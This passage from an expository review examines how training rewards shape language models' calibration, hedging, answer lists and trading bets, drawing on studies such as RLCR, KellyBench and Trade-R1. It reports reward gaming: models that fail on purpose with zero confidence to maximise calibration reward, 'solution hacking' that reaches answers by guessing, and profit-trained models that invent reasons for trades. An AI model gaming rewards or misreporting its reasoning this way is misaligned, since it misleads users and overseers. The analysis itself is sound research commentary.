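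Leading models differ widely on this measure. On the version of the test launched in October 2026, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rates in Google's Gemini 4 Argon (4%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (11%). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly, which is roughly 70% of the questions it did not answer correctly.

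The choice of scoring also changes which model looks best. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and its rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Carbon ranks above the Claude model on net score but would rank below it on right answers alone.

These figures do not isolate the effect of the reward, because Artificial Analysis tests finished models, which also differ in size and training text. The hallucination rate is also an imperfect measure of recklessness. A model that was 70% sure of every answer should attempt every question on this test, and would get a net score of about 40. But because it never abstained, all its failures would be wrong answers, and its hallucination rate would be 100%.

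Comparing successive models from one company removes some of the differences. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. (The firm revised the questions in October, so these rates are not directly comparable with the ones above.) A developer can evidently reduce guessing a great deal without losing right answers, but the figures don't show whether OpenAI did so by changing the reward.

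### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

A cleaner test is to train the same model twice with different rewards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with a method they call RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and then a confidence *q* that the answer is right. If *u* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is *u* minus the Brier score. Since *u*² equals *u*, this simplifies to

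*u* − (*q* − *u*)² = 2*qu* − *q*²,

which is the rule for paying a consultant both for a recommendation and for a prediction of its success. As with the consultant, an honest report earns *p*² on average when the answer has a chance *p* of being right, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its true confidence.

The RLCR reward is also equivalent to applying all of Kalai's confidence targets at once. For a target *t*, the score can be rescaled so that a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*. A model that states a confidence of *q* in effect answers at every target below *q* and abstains at every target above it. Its average score over all targets from 0 to 1 is *q* − *q*²/2 if it is right and −*q*²/2 if it is wrong, which is half the RLCR reward.

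Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 factual questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining information from two paragraphs. They supplied eight paragraphs with each question, but had removed one of the two necessary paragraphs for a third of the questions and both for another third. A good model should therefore be unsure of many answers. They used GRPO without dividing by the spread of rewards, which avoids the bias seen in the forecasting experiments. For comparison, they trained the same starting model with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward and asked for its confidence only afterwards.

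They tested the models on the original HotpotQA questions, with both paragraphs present, and on six other sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The table also includes a separate model they trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
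| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) on the training task but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The RLVR model's stated confidence was near 100% almost regardless of the question. If its confidence were always 100%, its ECE would equal its error rate, which was 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on the other sets, matching the ECE figures in the table. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

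The model was badly overconfident before training, so these results don't show that the right-or-wrong reward caused its overconfidence. On HotpotQA, RLVR reduced the ECE from 0.53 to 0.37 as the model's accuracy rose closer to its confidence. On the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The reward mostly left this overconfidence in place, as expected, because it doesn't depend on the stated confidence.

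Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave similar results. RLVR and RLCR were about equally accurate on mathematics (72.9% and 72.7%), but RLCR had a lower ECE (0.10 against 0.26). On other subjects, RLCR again had a lower ECE (0.25 against 0.49) but was slightly less accurate (50.9% against 52.5%). RLCR therefore does not reliably improve accuracy on unfamiliar questions, despite the small gain after the HotpotQA training.

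Part of the improvement could come from the instructions, since the RLCR model also had to write an analysis of its own uncertainty before giving a number. Damani and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA. Giving the RLVR model the same instructions lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, and telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward. The improvement was smaller in Qwen3-8B, a newer model, where ECE on HotpotQA was 0.23 with RLCR and 0.36 with RLVR.

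Damani and colleagues also tried rewarding abstention, with 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. This is again equivalent to a single confidence target of 50%. Accuracy was 62.1%, but when the researchers then told the model to answer every question and state its confidence, ECE was 0.31. A single target rewards a model for distinguishing confidence above 50% from confidence below it, but not for distinguishing 60% from 95%.

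Models trained with RLCR are still quite overconfident on unfamiliar questions, where their ECE of 0.21 remains large. When the researchers sampled several answers to one of these questions and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer, the total often exceeded 100%, although only one answer could be right.

### When failing on purpose pays

If a developer rewards calibration alone, a model can earn the highest possible reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. A consultant paid only for accurate predictions has the same incentive to recommend a product that is sure to fail and predict its failure. Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model already trained to answer HotpotQA questions using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so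 its accuracy fell to zero while its expected calibration error (ECE) was also zero, the best possible score. When they applied the reward only to the text that analysed and stated the confidence, so that training no longer altered the answers directly, accuracy stayed at 62.0%.

Adding 1 for a right answer removes this temptation under the Brier score but not under the logarithmic score. The logarithmic variant pays 1 + ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states its confidence honestly, the expected reward is

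*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns ln 1, which is 0.

| Chance that the answer is right | RLCR reward | Logarithmic variant |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Under the logarithmic variant, an honest attempt scores worse than a sure failure unless it has at least about a 65% chance of being right. At 50%, the model gains half a point on average for correctness but loses 0.69 for being unsure, compared with 0.25 under the Brier score. Larger rewards for right answers lower the break-even chance, to about 31% with 2 points and about 2% with 5. But Damani and colleagues prove that no finite reward removes the problem, because the logarithmic score's penalties have no upper limit.

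They tested the two rewards on an artificial task. The model saw up to five past draws from five options with hidden probabilities and had to predict the next draw. Most predictions had well under a 65% chance of being right. The instructions told the model that if it was really unsure, it could answer −1, which was not one of the options, with a confidence of 0. The model soon gave that answer to nearly every question under the logarithmic reward, so its accuracy was 0% and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0. With the Brier score, the same model kept making real predictions and reached an accuracy of 34.4% with an ECE of 0.02.

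This experiment confirms the calculation, but it made deliberate failure very easy to find. On HotpotQA, where the instructions offered no such option, the logarithmic variant reached 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, only slightly worse than RLCR. Damani and colleagues suspect that the outcome depends on the questions and the size of the model. The absence of that option can't be the whole explanation, since a model rewarded for calibration alone failed on purpose on the same task without it. Under the logarithmic variant, however, honest attempts still earned more reward than deliberate failure on the easier questions, which may have been enough to keep the model trying on the harder ones too.

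### Two attempts at one question

All the rewards so far apply to one answer at a time. Developers also judge models by pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right, and some train on it. Pass@*k* makes sense when a program can pick out the right answer, for example by running several versions of a piece of code. Training on it also encourages a model to vary its answers across attempts.

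Suppose a model thinks three answers have chances of 50%, 30% and 20% of being right. It draws two answers independently, giving answer *i* with probability *q*ᵢ each time, and earns 1 if either draw is right. It fails with probability

0.5(1 − *q*₁)² + 0.3(1 − *q*₂)² + 0.2(1 − *q*₃)².

At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another makes no difference, so the belief in each answer times (1 − *q*ᵢ) must be the same for all three. The values of *q*ᵢ also add up to 1, so they are about 0.61, 0.35 and 0.03.

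| Sampling policy | Chance that one of two draws is right | Chance that a single draw is right |
|---|---|---|
| Always the top answer | 50% | 50% |
| In proportion to beliefs | 60% | 38% |
| Best for two draws | 61% | 42% |

Matching the beliefs is the best policy when there are only two possible answers. With more than two, the best policy is neither to match the beliefs nor to repeat the top answer. If the beliefs were 50%, 35% and 15%, the model should never try the least likely answer. With ten attempts and the original beliefs, it should give the three answers 37%, 33% and 30% of the time, so it would be hard to tell from the frequencies which one it believed.

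The last column shows how this hedge harms users. A person who asks the model once gets a right answer 42% of the time, compared with 50% from a model that always gives its best answer. A user who assumes that the model's answer is the one to which it assigns the highest probability will often be mistaken, even though the model has not misstated a probability.

Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead pushes models towards repeating their top answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) cites findings by Wu and Choi and by Yue and colleagues that RLVR improves accuracy on a single attempt but narrows the range of answers, which can reduce success over many attempts. Others, including Walder and Karkhanis, have responded by training on the joint success of several separate attempts.

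### Training a model to list its answers

Independent draws waste attempts because they often repeat the same answer. In the example above, a model that lists its two most likely answers in one response would succeed 80% of the time. Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to list three different answers, rewarding it for the number that were right. When a question has only one right answer, this is the same as rewarding pass@3.

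The experiments used HotpotQA questions with one or both of the important paragraphs missing, and a set of medical cases in which the symptoms may fit several diagnoses. The table compares the trained model with one trained with ordinary RLVR to give a single answer.

| Training and use | Right answers per case, medical | Top answer right, medical | Right answers per question, HotpotQA | Top answer right, HotpotQA |
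|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, sampled three times | 0.62 | 50% | 0.17 | 19% |
| One answer, then asked to list three | 0.67 | 42% | 0.23 | 17% |
| Trained to list three | 0.79 | 42% | 0.27 | 19% |

For the model sampled three times, the "top answer" is one of its three answers, picked at random. Training a model to give lists produced more right answers than only asking for lists. When Puri and colleagues collected 30 diagnoses per patient from each model, the one trained to give lists averaged about eight different diagnoses and the other model about four.

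On the medical cases, the first diagnosis on the list was right less often than a single answer from the RLVR model. The reward doesn't penalize this, because it counts right answers regardless of their order. But the RLVR model did just as badly when the researchers merely asked it for a list, so the drop may come more from the list format than from the new reward. The list would serve a doctor better than the single answer if the doctor could order tests for all three diagnoses, but worse if the doctor read only the first.

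A list of diagnoses is more useful when each has its own probability, because the reader can see which one the model rates most likely. Puri and colleagues added a version of RLCR that subtracts the average Brier score of the three stated confidences from the reward. With this reward, the model still gave several diagnoses for each medical case. The ECE for the top diagnosis fell from 0.16 to 0.01, and the number of right diagnoses hardly changed.

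It did much worse on HotpotQA, where the ECE for the top answer fell only from 0.38 to 0.31. A single-answer model trained with RLCR had an ECE of 0.13. Puri and colleagues found that the model strongly tended to give three confidences that added up to 100%, even though fewer than 30% of its lists contained the right answer. It would have received a higher reward for stating lower confidences. But training reinforces only outputs that a model produces, and this one seldom produced a total well below 100%.

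Puri and colleagues also trained a model to write three programs for each coding task. It produced 1.35 working programs per task, compared with 0.98 from three separate attempts by the RLVR model, and its first program worked 49% of the time, compared with 29%. These gains are harder to interpret as hedging, because several programs can be right at once. Three slightly different copies of one method would earn 3 points if the method worked and nothing if it didn't. Three independent methods with the same chance of working would earn the same on average, so the reward doesn't favour independent methods over near-copies.

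The measure of variety was also lenient. Puri and colleagues counted two programs as different if their syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code, differed. In one example they print, the task was to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of the model's three programs convert the numbers to text and compare the lengths, and differ only in which intermediate results they store in variables. The reported average of 2.98 different programs out of 3 therefore overstates how many different approaches the model tried.

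### Lists and vague answers under a lenient grader

A model can also list several answers when the developer wants only one. Exact matching gives this no credit, because "Paris or Lyon" does not match "Paris". Language models grade more leniently. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten tests, four of which use language models as graders, and warn that these graders occasionally accept a wrong answer.

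If a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, naming the top two includes the right one 80% of the time. If the grader accepts such a response with probability *g* whenever one of the two is right, the expected reward is 0.8*g* for naming both and 0.5 for naming only the best one. Naming both therefore has the higher expected reward when *g* is above 62.5%. A developer can remove the incentive to name several answers by dividing the credit by the number given. The expected reward is then the average probability of the listed answers, which can't exceed the probability of the best one.

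A model can gain from vague wording even if the grader rarely accepts it. If the model knows only that a birthday is in autumn, it has about a 1 in 91 chance of guessing the date, so "sometime in autumn" scores better on average than a guess if the grader accepts it more than 1 time in 91. Here, though, the vague answer is also the honest one, and Kalai and colleagues criticise strict grading for favouring a bluff such as "September 30". A grader that scaled partial credit to the answer's precision could reward what the model knows without rewarding the bluff.

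Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, measured a different way of satisfying a grader that checks only the final answer. In what they call solution hacking, a model reaches the right answer by guessing, searching through candidates or working backwards from a remembered answer, without the derivation the problem requires. One problem asked for the six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. The model estimated their size from the number's sixth root, then tried nearby primes until a set fitted. Another model wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing an answer. These responses commit to one definite answer, so the hedge or gamble appears only in the reasoning.

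Ren and colleagues used a language model to judge how each solution had reached its answer. It flagged shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% of solutions to international olympiad-level problems and 37.4% of solutions on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. Depending on the model tested, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers counted as correct came from such shortcuts.

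These percentages are rough. Ren and colleagues checked their automatic judging against the verdicts of experts with doctorates on 300 solutions, and the two agreed about 75% of the time. The automatic method missed about 39% of the solutions that the experts considered hacked, and the experts had passed about a third of the solutions it flagged. Searching through candidates can also be a valid method if it covers every possibility. And since the researchers tested finished models, they can't tell from their results whether right-or-wrong rewards in training produced the shortcuts.

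Ren and colleagues also tested what happens when models are allowed to abstain. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, models given ordinary instructions never abstained and answered 50.6% correctly. When told to avoid shortcuts and to abstain if they could not derive the answer properly, they abstained on 27.3% of the problems, and accuracy fell to 37.3%. Of the 13.3 percentage points lost, 7.3 had come from shortcuts. The other 6.0 had come from answers that the judge had accepted as properly derived, so the models also lost some right answers that they had reached legitimately.

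## Language models judged or trained on trading profit

A model that trades has to turn its forecast into a bet, so its profit also depends on the bet's price and size. A poor forecaster can make money while a good one goes broke. Profit is therefore hard to interpret as a measure of forecasting skill, and a model trained on it may learn something else.

### When accuracy and profit part ways

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an overconfident forecaster who profits. An event has a 60% chance of happening, a contract on it costs 50 cents, and the forecaster says 90%. The market price is closer to the true probability, but buying one contract still earns 10 cents on average because the forecaster is on the right side of the price, as in Turtel and colleagues' betting simulation.

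Whether the profit lasts depends on the stake. At a price of 50 cents, the Kelly fraction is 80% of wealth for a forecaster who believes the chance is 90%, but only 20% for the true chance of 60%. Staking 80% makes an average profit of 16% of wealth per bet. But each win multiplies wealth by 1.8 and each loss multiplies it by 0.2, so over a long series wealth shrinks by about a quarter per bet.

In another example, a forecaster who is more accurate than the market loses money by Kelly betting. The event has three possible outcomes.

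| Outcome | True chance | Market price | Forecast | Contracts bought per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 80 cents | 64% | 0.8 |
| B | 10% | 10 cents | 32% | 3.2 |
| C | 80% | 10 cents | 4% | 0.4 |

The forecast is slightly closer to the truth than the prices are, with a total squared distance of 0.92 compared with 0.98. But a Kelly bettor, who divides each dollar among the outcomes in proportion to the forecast, gets back an average of 72 cents per dollar.

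This example depends on the choice of score. The forecaster beats the market on the Brier score but does worse on the logarithmic score, because the forecaster gave a probability of only 4% to the outcome that usually happens. Kelly betting corresponds to the logarithmic score, so a forecaster who beat the market on that score would have made money by betting this way.

### Betting in proportion to the disagreement

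Gu and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score has a matching betting strategy, which they call proper betting. The strategy has a positive expected profit if the forecaster beats the market on that score and the bets don't move the price too much.

For the Brier score and a yes-or-no question, the strategy is to buy contracts in proportion to the gap between the forecast and the price. Write *p* for the true chance, *q* for the forecast and *m* for the market price. Buying 2(*q* − *m*) contracts has an expected profit of

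2(*q* − *m*)(*p* − *m*) = (*p* − *m*)² − (*p* − *q*)² + (*q* − *m*)².

A negative number of contracts means a bet against the event. The first two terms on the right together give the forecaster's advantage over the market in expected Brier score. The third is the squared difference between forecast and price, which is never negative. For the overconfident forecaster, the terms are 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.08, so the third term outweighs the forecaster's worse accuracy.

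On a single yes-or-no question, any bet on the right side of the price has a positive expected profit, whatever its size. When a forecaster bets on many questions, the relative sizes of the bets can determine whether the total expected profit is positive. Suppose four contracts each cost 50 cents. The forecaster correctly gives the first event a 90% chance, but gives each of the others 52% when the true chance is 30%. This forecaster beats the market on the average Brier score. Buying one contract of each gains an expected 40 cents on the first and loses 20 cents on each of the others, for an expected total loss of 20 cents. Proper betting buys 0.8 of the first contract and 0.04 of each of the others, for an expected profit of about 30 cents.

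Gu and colleagues also prove that proper betting is essentially the only strategy with this guarantee. A forecaster who knows the true chances could make more profit by betting more.

Proper betting can make use of an honest forecast, but its profit would be a bad reward for training a model to forecast honestly. When the true chance is above the price, expected profit rises in a straight line with the reported chance *q*, so a model trained on profit would do best to report 100%. An automated market maker, a program that sells contracts and raises the price with each sale, removes this incentive to exaggerate. Gu and colleagues show that the extra cost of moving the price from *m* to *q* exactly cancels the disagreement term. The remaining profit is the advantage in the proper score, so honest reporting is best. But the largest prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, match buyers with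 sellers instead. A small bet there barely moves the price, so the incentive to exaggerate remains.

### Returns on AI forecasts

Gu and colleagues tested these strategies on 94,453 forecasts that 18 leading AI models had made about Kalshi and Polymarket events, simulating the bets at the prices quoted at the time. The table shows the results of Brier-based proper betting for some of the top forecasters, as percentages of the money spent. The two versions of GPT-5.5 used different prompts.

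| Model | Return from accuracy | Return from disagreement | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +11.7% | +27.2% | +38.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3% | +16.7% | +29.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9% | +15.9% | +26.7% |
| GPT-5.5, prompt B | −15.4% | +32.2% | +16.8% |
| GPT-5.5, prompt C | −15.6% | +22.9% | +7.3% |

Both versions of GPT-5.5 made a profit even though they forecast worse than the market. Ranking models by profit alone would therefore overstate their accuracy. Most of the 18 models lost money, so these two results are among the best.

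The published comparisons imply that full Kelly betting on the same forecasts lost the entire stake for four of these five entries and earned more than 1,200% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a very large margin of error. Gu and colleagues attribute the losses to the method's sensitivity to miscalibrated probabilities. A Kelly bettor who gives an event a 100% chance stakes everything on it and loses everything if the event doesn't happen.

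The simulations assumed that bets never moved prices. To test whether the method works with real fees and limited liquidity, Gu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 a $200 account on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. It traded in 129 markets and ended with $360.67, a return of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%, so a few trades produced most of the profit. The trial was far too short to establish how much the model could earn.

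### Betting through a football season

In the live trial, a formula set the size of each bet. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) left that decision to the model. It tested leading models of early 2026 in a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League season, with about 120 days of matches. Before each day's matches, the model saw the bookmakers' odds, could write and run its own prediction programs, and chose its bets. The reward for each day was the change in the logarithm of the model's wealth. The table shows returns over five runs per model.

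| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit, and 6 ended in bankruptcy. A logarithmic reward gives a model no reason to risk bankruptcy, so mistakes explain the bankruptcies better. In 9 runs, the model used no principled rule for the size of its bets. In 7, it wrote code to calculate Kelly stakes but never used it. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct Kelly function but couldn't format the commands needed to run it. One of its runs ended when it accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on a match between Burnley and Luton.

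Better staking would have limited the losses but not produced a reliable profit. On the bets they placed, the models' probabilities were less accurate than the bookmakers', and the odds also included a margin of about 5% for the bookmaker. For a bettor with no edge, the reward favours staking as little as possible. The rules required at least one bet on each match day but allowed penny bets. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded from its results that it couldn't beat the market and placed penny bets for the rest of the season.

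Grady and colleagues also compared the models with a human who had two years' experience of modelling football. That person spent a week on the task and earned 5.1% from just 39 bets. The person's probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money over those bets, so the profit is weak evidence of skill. A single season is also too short to rank the best models, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did not differ significantly.

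These models were trained after the season had finished, so their training data may have included some results. GPT-5.4 wrote that it remembered Manchester City beating Burnley 3–0 but that its instructions required it to rely on a statistical model. Using remembered results would have raised returns, so it can't explain the losses.

In commercial trading systems, the model may not control the size of its bets. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes six months of trading by two groups of language-model agents. A slider in the software fixed how much they borrowed to enlarge their trades, even as market volatility varied by a factor of 5.7. One setting of the slider accounted for 62% of liquidations, in which a trading platform closes a position because its losses have become too large. These losses are poor evidence of the models' attitude to risk because they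 mostly reflect the slider setting.

### More accurate but less profitable

All these models were judged on profit but not necessarily trained on it. In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to trade Bitcoin, but rewarded it for accuracy rather than profit. The model used daily prices, trading volume and technical indicators to predict whether the next day's market would rise, fall or stay roughly level. They first trained it on labelled examples, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the right category and 0 for a wrong one, plus a similar reward for following the required format.

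Training made the model significantly more accurate than the original. In simulated trading, however, it earned a lower cumulative return.

A reward for predicting the right category ignores the size of price movements, so it can favour unprofitable answers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the price will stay level, a 30% chance that it will rise by 4%, and a 20% chance that it will fall by 2%. "Level" is the answer most likely to be right, but a trader who acts on it makes no trade and earns nothing, while buying would earn 0.8% on average.

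Jang and colleagues attribute the result to this kind of mismatch and also call it reward hacking. Mismatch is the simpler explanation, because the model learned what the researchers rewarded. The study covers one asset in one test period, so it can't establish how often accuracy training reduces profit, and missing a few large price movements could account for the difference. But *The Losing Winner* shows that a model can lose trading profit by getting better at forecasting, without gambling or misreporting.

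### A model trained on stock returns

Developers can avoid this mismatch by basing the reward on what happens in the market. *FinSMART* (2026) does this for a model that rates the sentiment of financial news, and *Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does it for a model that picks stocks.

Researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on daily briefings about the Chinese stock market from July 2024 to June 2025. Each briefing came with one of 15 investing styles, such as looking for reliable dividends or companies recovering from trouble. The model explained its reasoning and chose a few stocks. Its reward was the stocks' return over the next ten days, minus the return of the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, and 0.3% for trading costs.

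The researchers compared this profit-only reward with two others that also used a "grounding" score from 0 to 1. Another language model assigned the score based on whether the reasoning matched the news, the choice followed from the reasoning, and the choice matched the news. One reward added twice the grounding score to the return. The other used the score to scale the return, so that well-grounded reasoning increased the reward for gains and reduced the penalty for losses.

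They tested all the models on Chinese and American stocks from July to October 2025. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Model | Return, Chinese stocks | Grounding, Chinese stocks | Return, US stocks | Grounding, US stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market index | 17.9% | – | 10.4% | – |
| Untrained | 32.6% | 0.90 | 16.9% | 0.77 |
| Profit only | 37.6% | 0.44 | 12.6% | 0.66 |
| Grounding added | 39.4% | 0.96 | 11.4% | 0.76 |
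| Return scaled by grounding | 37.8% | 0.97 | 15.3% | 0.78 |

Training on profit alone raised the return on Chinese stocks by 5 percentage points, but halved the grounding score and lowered the return on American stocks. The rate of invented facts on Chinese stocks rose from 2% to 23%. Sun and colleagues conclude that models trained this way become "momentum machines", which memorize stocks that did well in the past and make up reasons for choosing them.

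### Gambling, memorized winners or invented reasons

The results show little sign of gambling. The reward counts gains and losses equally, so it doesn't favour risk on average. On Chinese stocks, the largest fall from a previous peak, called the maximum drawdown, was 9.8% for the untrained model and 10.9% after profit-only training. That difference is about as large as the variation between runs of the untrained model. The Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above a safe rate by volatility, rose from 2.79 to 3.03. These ratios and the returns together imply that volatility rose by only about 4%.

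But the test would have hidden a good deal of gambling, because it spread the bets however concentrated each answer was. The researchers combined the choices made under all the investing styles, gave larger companies more weight, and divided the money into ten parts, reinvesting one part each day.

The training method could still have encouraged hidden risks. Sun and colleagues used standard GRPO, which divides rewards by their spread, a step that made forecasting models overconfident. Suppose half the answers choose a stock that matches the index, and the other half choose one that beats it by 1% nine times out of ten and trails it by 15% the tenth time, so that it trails by 0.6% on average. The division makes every win and loss the same size, so training favours the second stock. This strategy would look good in most short tests, like a hedge fund that hides rare losses. Sun and colleagues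 say that normalizing rewards within each group, by subtracting the average and then dividing, is crucial for removing the market's overall trend, but the subtraction alone would remove a trend that affects every answer equally.

Memorization would explain why the gains on Chinese stocks didn't carry over to American ones. A model that had learned which Chinese companies did well in the training year would keep choosing them and profit if they kept rising, but it wouldn't have learned which American companies to choose. But the model trained with grounding added to its reward did even worse on American stocks, at 11.4%, despite a much better grounding score. All three trained models did worse there than the untrained one, so weak grounding can't be the main reason the gains didn't carry over. The models may instead have learned patterns specific to China, whether company names or more general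 habits.

Researchers could test whether a model has memorized which stocks did well by replacing company names with neutral labels, which would sharply reduce its returns if it had. They could also give the model another day's news, which would barely alter its choices if it were relying on memory.

The evidence that the written reasons stopped matching the trades is stronger. The profit-only reward did not depend on the explanation, just as a right-or-wrong reward does not depend on stated confidence, so nothing in the reward kept the explanation accurate. The drop from 0.90 to 0.44 is too large to dismiss as a quirk of the AI judge, although a check by human readers would make the number more trustworthy.

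However, a high grounding score doesn't show that the reasoning produced the trade. Compared with profit-only training, scaling the return by grounding raised the score from 0.44 to 0.97, but the two models' returns on Chinese stocks were almost identical, at 37.8% and 37.6%. The models may have chosen similar stocks, with one explaining its choices better. The same judge also provided both the training reward and the final score, so part of the improvement may be specific to that judge.

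None of the returns is strong evidence of long-term skill. Both markets rose strongly during the four-month test, and all five runs of each model covered the same months, so the variation between runs understates the role of luck. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) warns that short test periods and small selections of stocks make language models look like better traders than they are. The Chinese index also had a Sharpe ratio of 3.31, higher than any of the models', so the models' extra returns came with a proportionally larger increase in risk.

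### A hedge hidden in the explanation

Sun and colleagues also tried multiplying the return by the grounding score, which gave the model an unusual way to hedge. A grounding score of 0.5 instead of 1 would halve both the reward for a gain and the penalty for a loss, so a model that expected a stock to do badly could reduce its risk by giving weaker reasoning. The grounding score averaged 0.71 on profitable trades and 0.58 on losing ones. The model can't have known the results in advance, but it may have been able to tell which trades were doubtful. Weak reasoning may also lead to worse trades, which would produce the same pattern.

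The reward that scales returns by grounding closes this loophole. With a grounding score of *s*, it multiplies gains by 0.5 + *s* and losses by 2 − *s*, so better grounding raises the reward on both winning and losing trades. The grounding score stayed at 0.97 even on losing trades.

But this reward favours risk once a model has learned to write well-grounded explanations, much as a performance fee does. When *s* is 1, it multiplies gains by 1.5 and leaves losses unchanged, so a bet that is equally likely to gain or lose 10% has an average reward of 2.5%, although its average profit is zero. The maximum drawdown on Chinese stocks was 12.0% with this reward, compared with 10.9% for profit alone. It was also 12.0% with a reward that simply adds grounding to profit, which doesn't favour risk, so the uneven treatment of gains and losses probably doesn't explain the difference.

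### Charging the model for risk

Some developers adjust the reward directly for risk. Trading-R1, a language-model trader from 2025, uses volatility-adjusted returns, although Sun and colleagues still consider it mainly driven by outcomes. This adjustment can change which trade earns the higher reward. Suppose one stock has an expected return of 1% and a volatility of 2%, and another has an expected return of 1.5% and a volatility of 6%. The second has the higher expected profit, but the first has the higher ratio of return to volatility.

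The ratio can't be used to decide how much to bet, because doubling the stake doubles both the return and the volatility. It also doesn't reflect rare losses that haven't happened yet.

Other rewards penalize drawdowns. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026) uses a language model to score news, then passes the scores to a separate, much smaller neural network that trades. The trader's reward at each step is

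0.0001 × (change in wealth ÷ starting wealth) − 0.1 × (drawdown)².

Squaring penalizes one deep drawdown much more than several shallow ones. With these coefficients, a gain of 1% adds 0.000001 to the reward, while being 1% below the previous peak subtracts 0.00001 at every step. A trader that maximized this reward would give far more weight to avoiding drawdowns than to making money.

*PPO-HRAP* (2026) describes another neural-network trader, which is penalized only when its drawdown increases, so it isn't penalized repeatedly for an old loss. The penalty is also larger when the VIX, a measure of how volatile investors expect American stocks to be, is unusually high. This encourages caution in turbulent markets but does little about risks that build up while markets are calm.

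### Training directly on betting profit

The logarithm of wealth is a more principled way to penalize risk, but bankruptcy gives a reward of minus infinity, which a training algorithm can't use. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) at General Reasoning, the company that created KellyBench, describe a method that avoids this problem. They trained a model with 120 billion parameters on 147 kinds of task, including betting on football, tennis, cricket and prediction markets.

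The method compares several runs of the same task. If *W* is a run's final wealth divided by its starting wealth, the run's advantage is proportional to

(1/β) × (*W*ᵝ ÷ the group's average of *W*ᵝ − 1).

At β = 1, the function rewards wealth itself, with no aversion to risk. As β approaches zero, the function approaches the logarithmic reward. Zarov and colleagues chose β = 0.2582, which limits the penalty for bankruptcy to about −3.9 before scaling. At this β, the best policy stakes about 33% of wealth on a contract that costs 60 cents when the belief is 70%, compared with 25% under the logarithmic reward and 100% at β = 1.

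On KellyBench's test season, which was not used in training, the new model lost 4.4% of its money. Nemotron 3 Super, which Nvidia developed from the same base model, lost 98.7%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the betting reward, because the two models were trained differently throughout and the new model also became much better at programming, which KellyBench requires. The new model may have lost so little because it forecast well or just because it bet less.

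The model can also hire copies of itself to work as a team. Teams did worse at betting, losing 11.5% with up to two hires and 22.8% with up to eight, possibly because more analysts find more patterns that look profitable by chance. The human expert in the KellyBench study designed about 260 features for predicting matches and kept fewer than 10.

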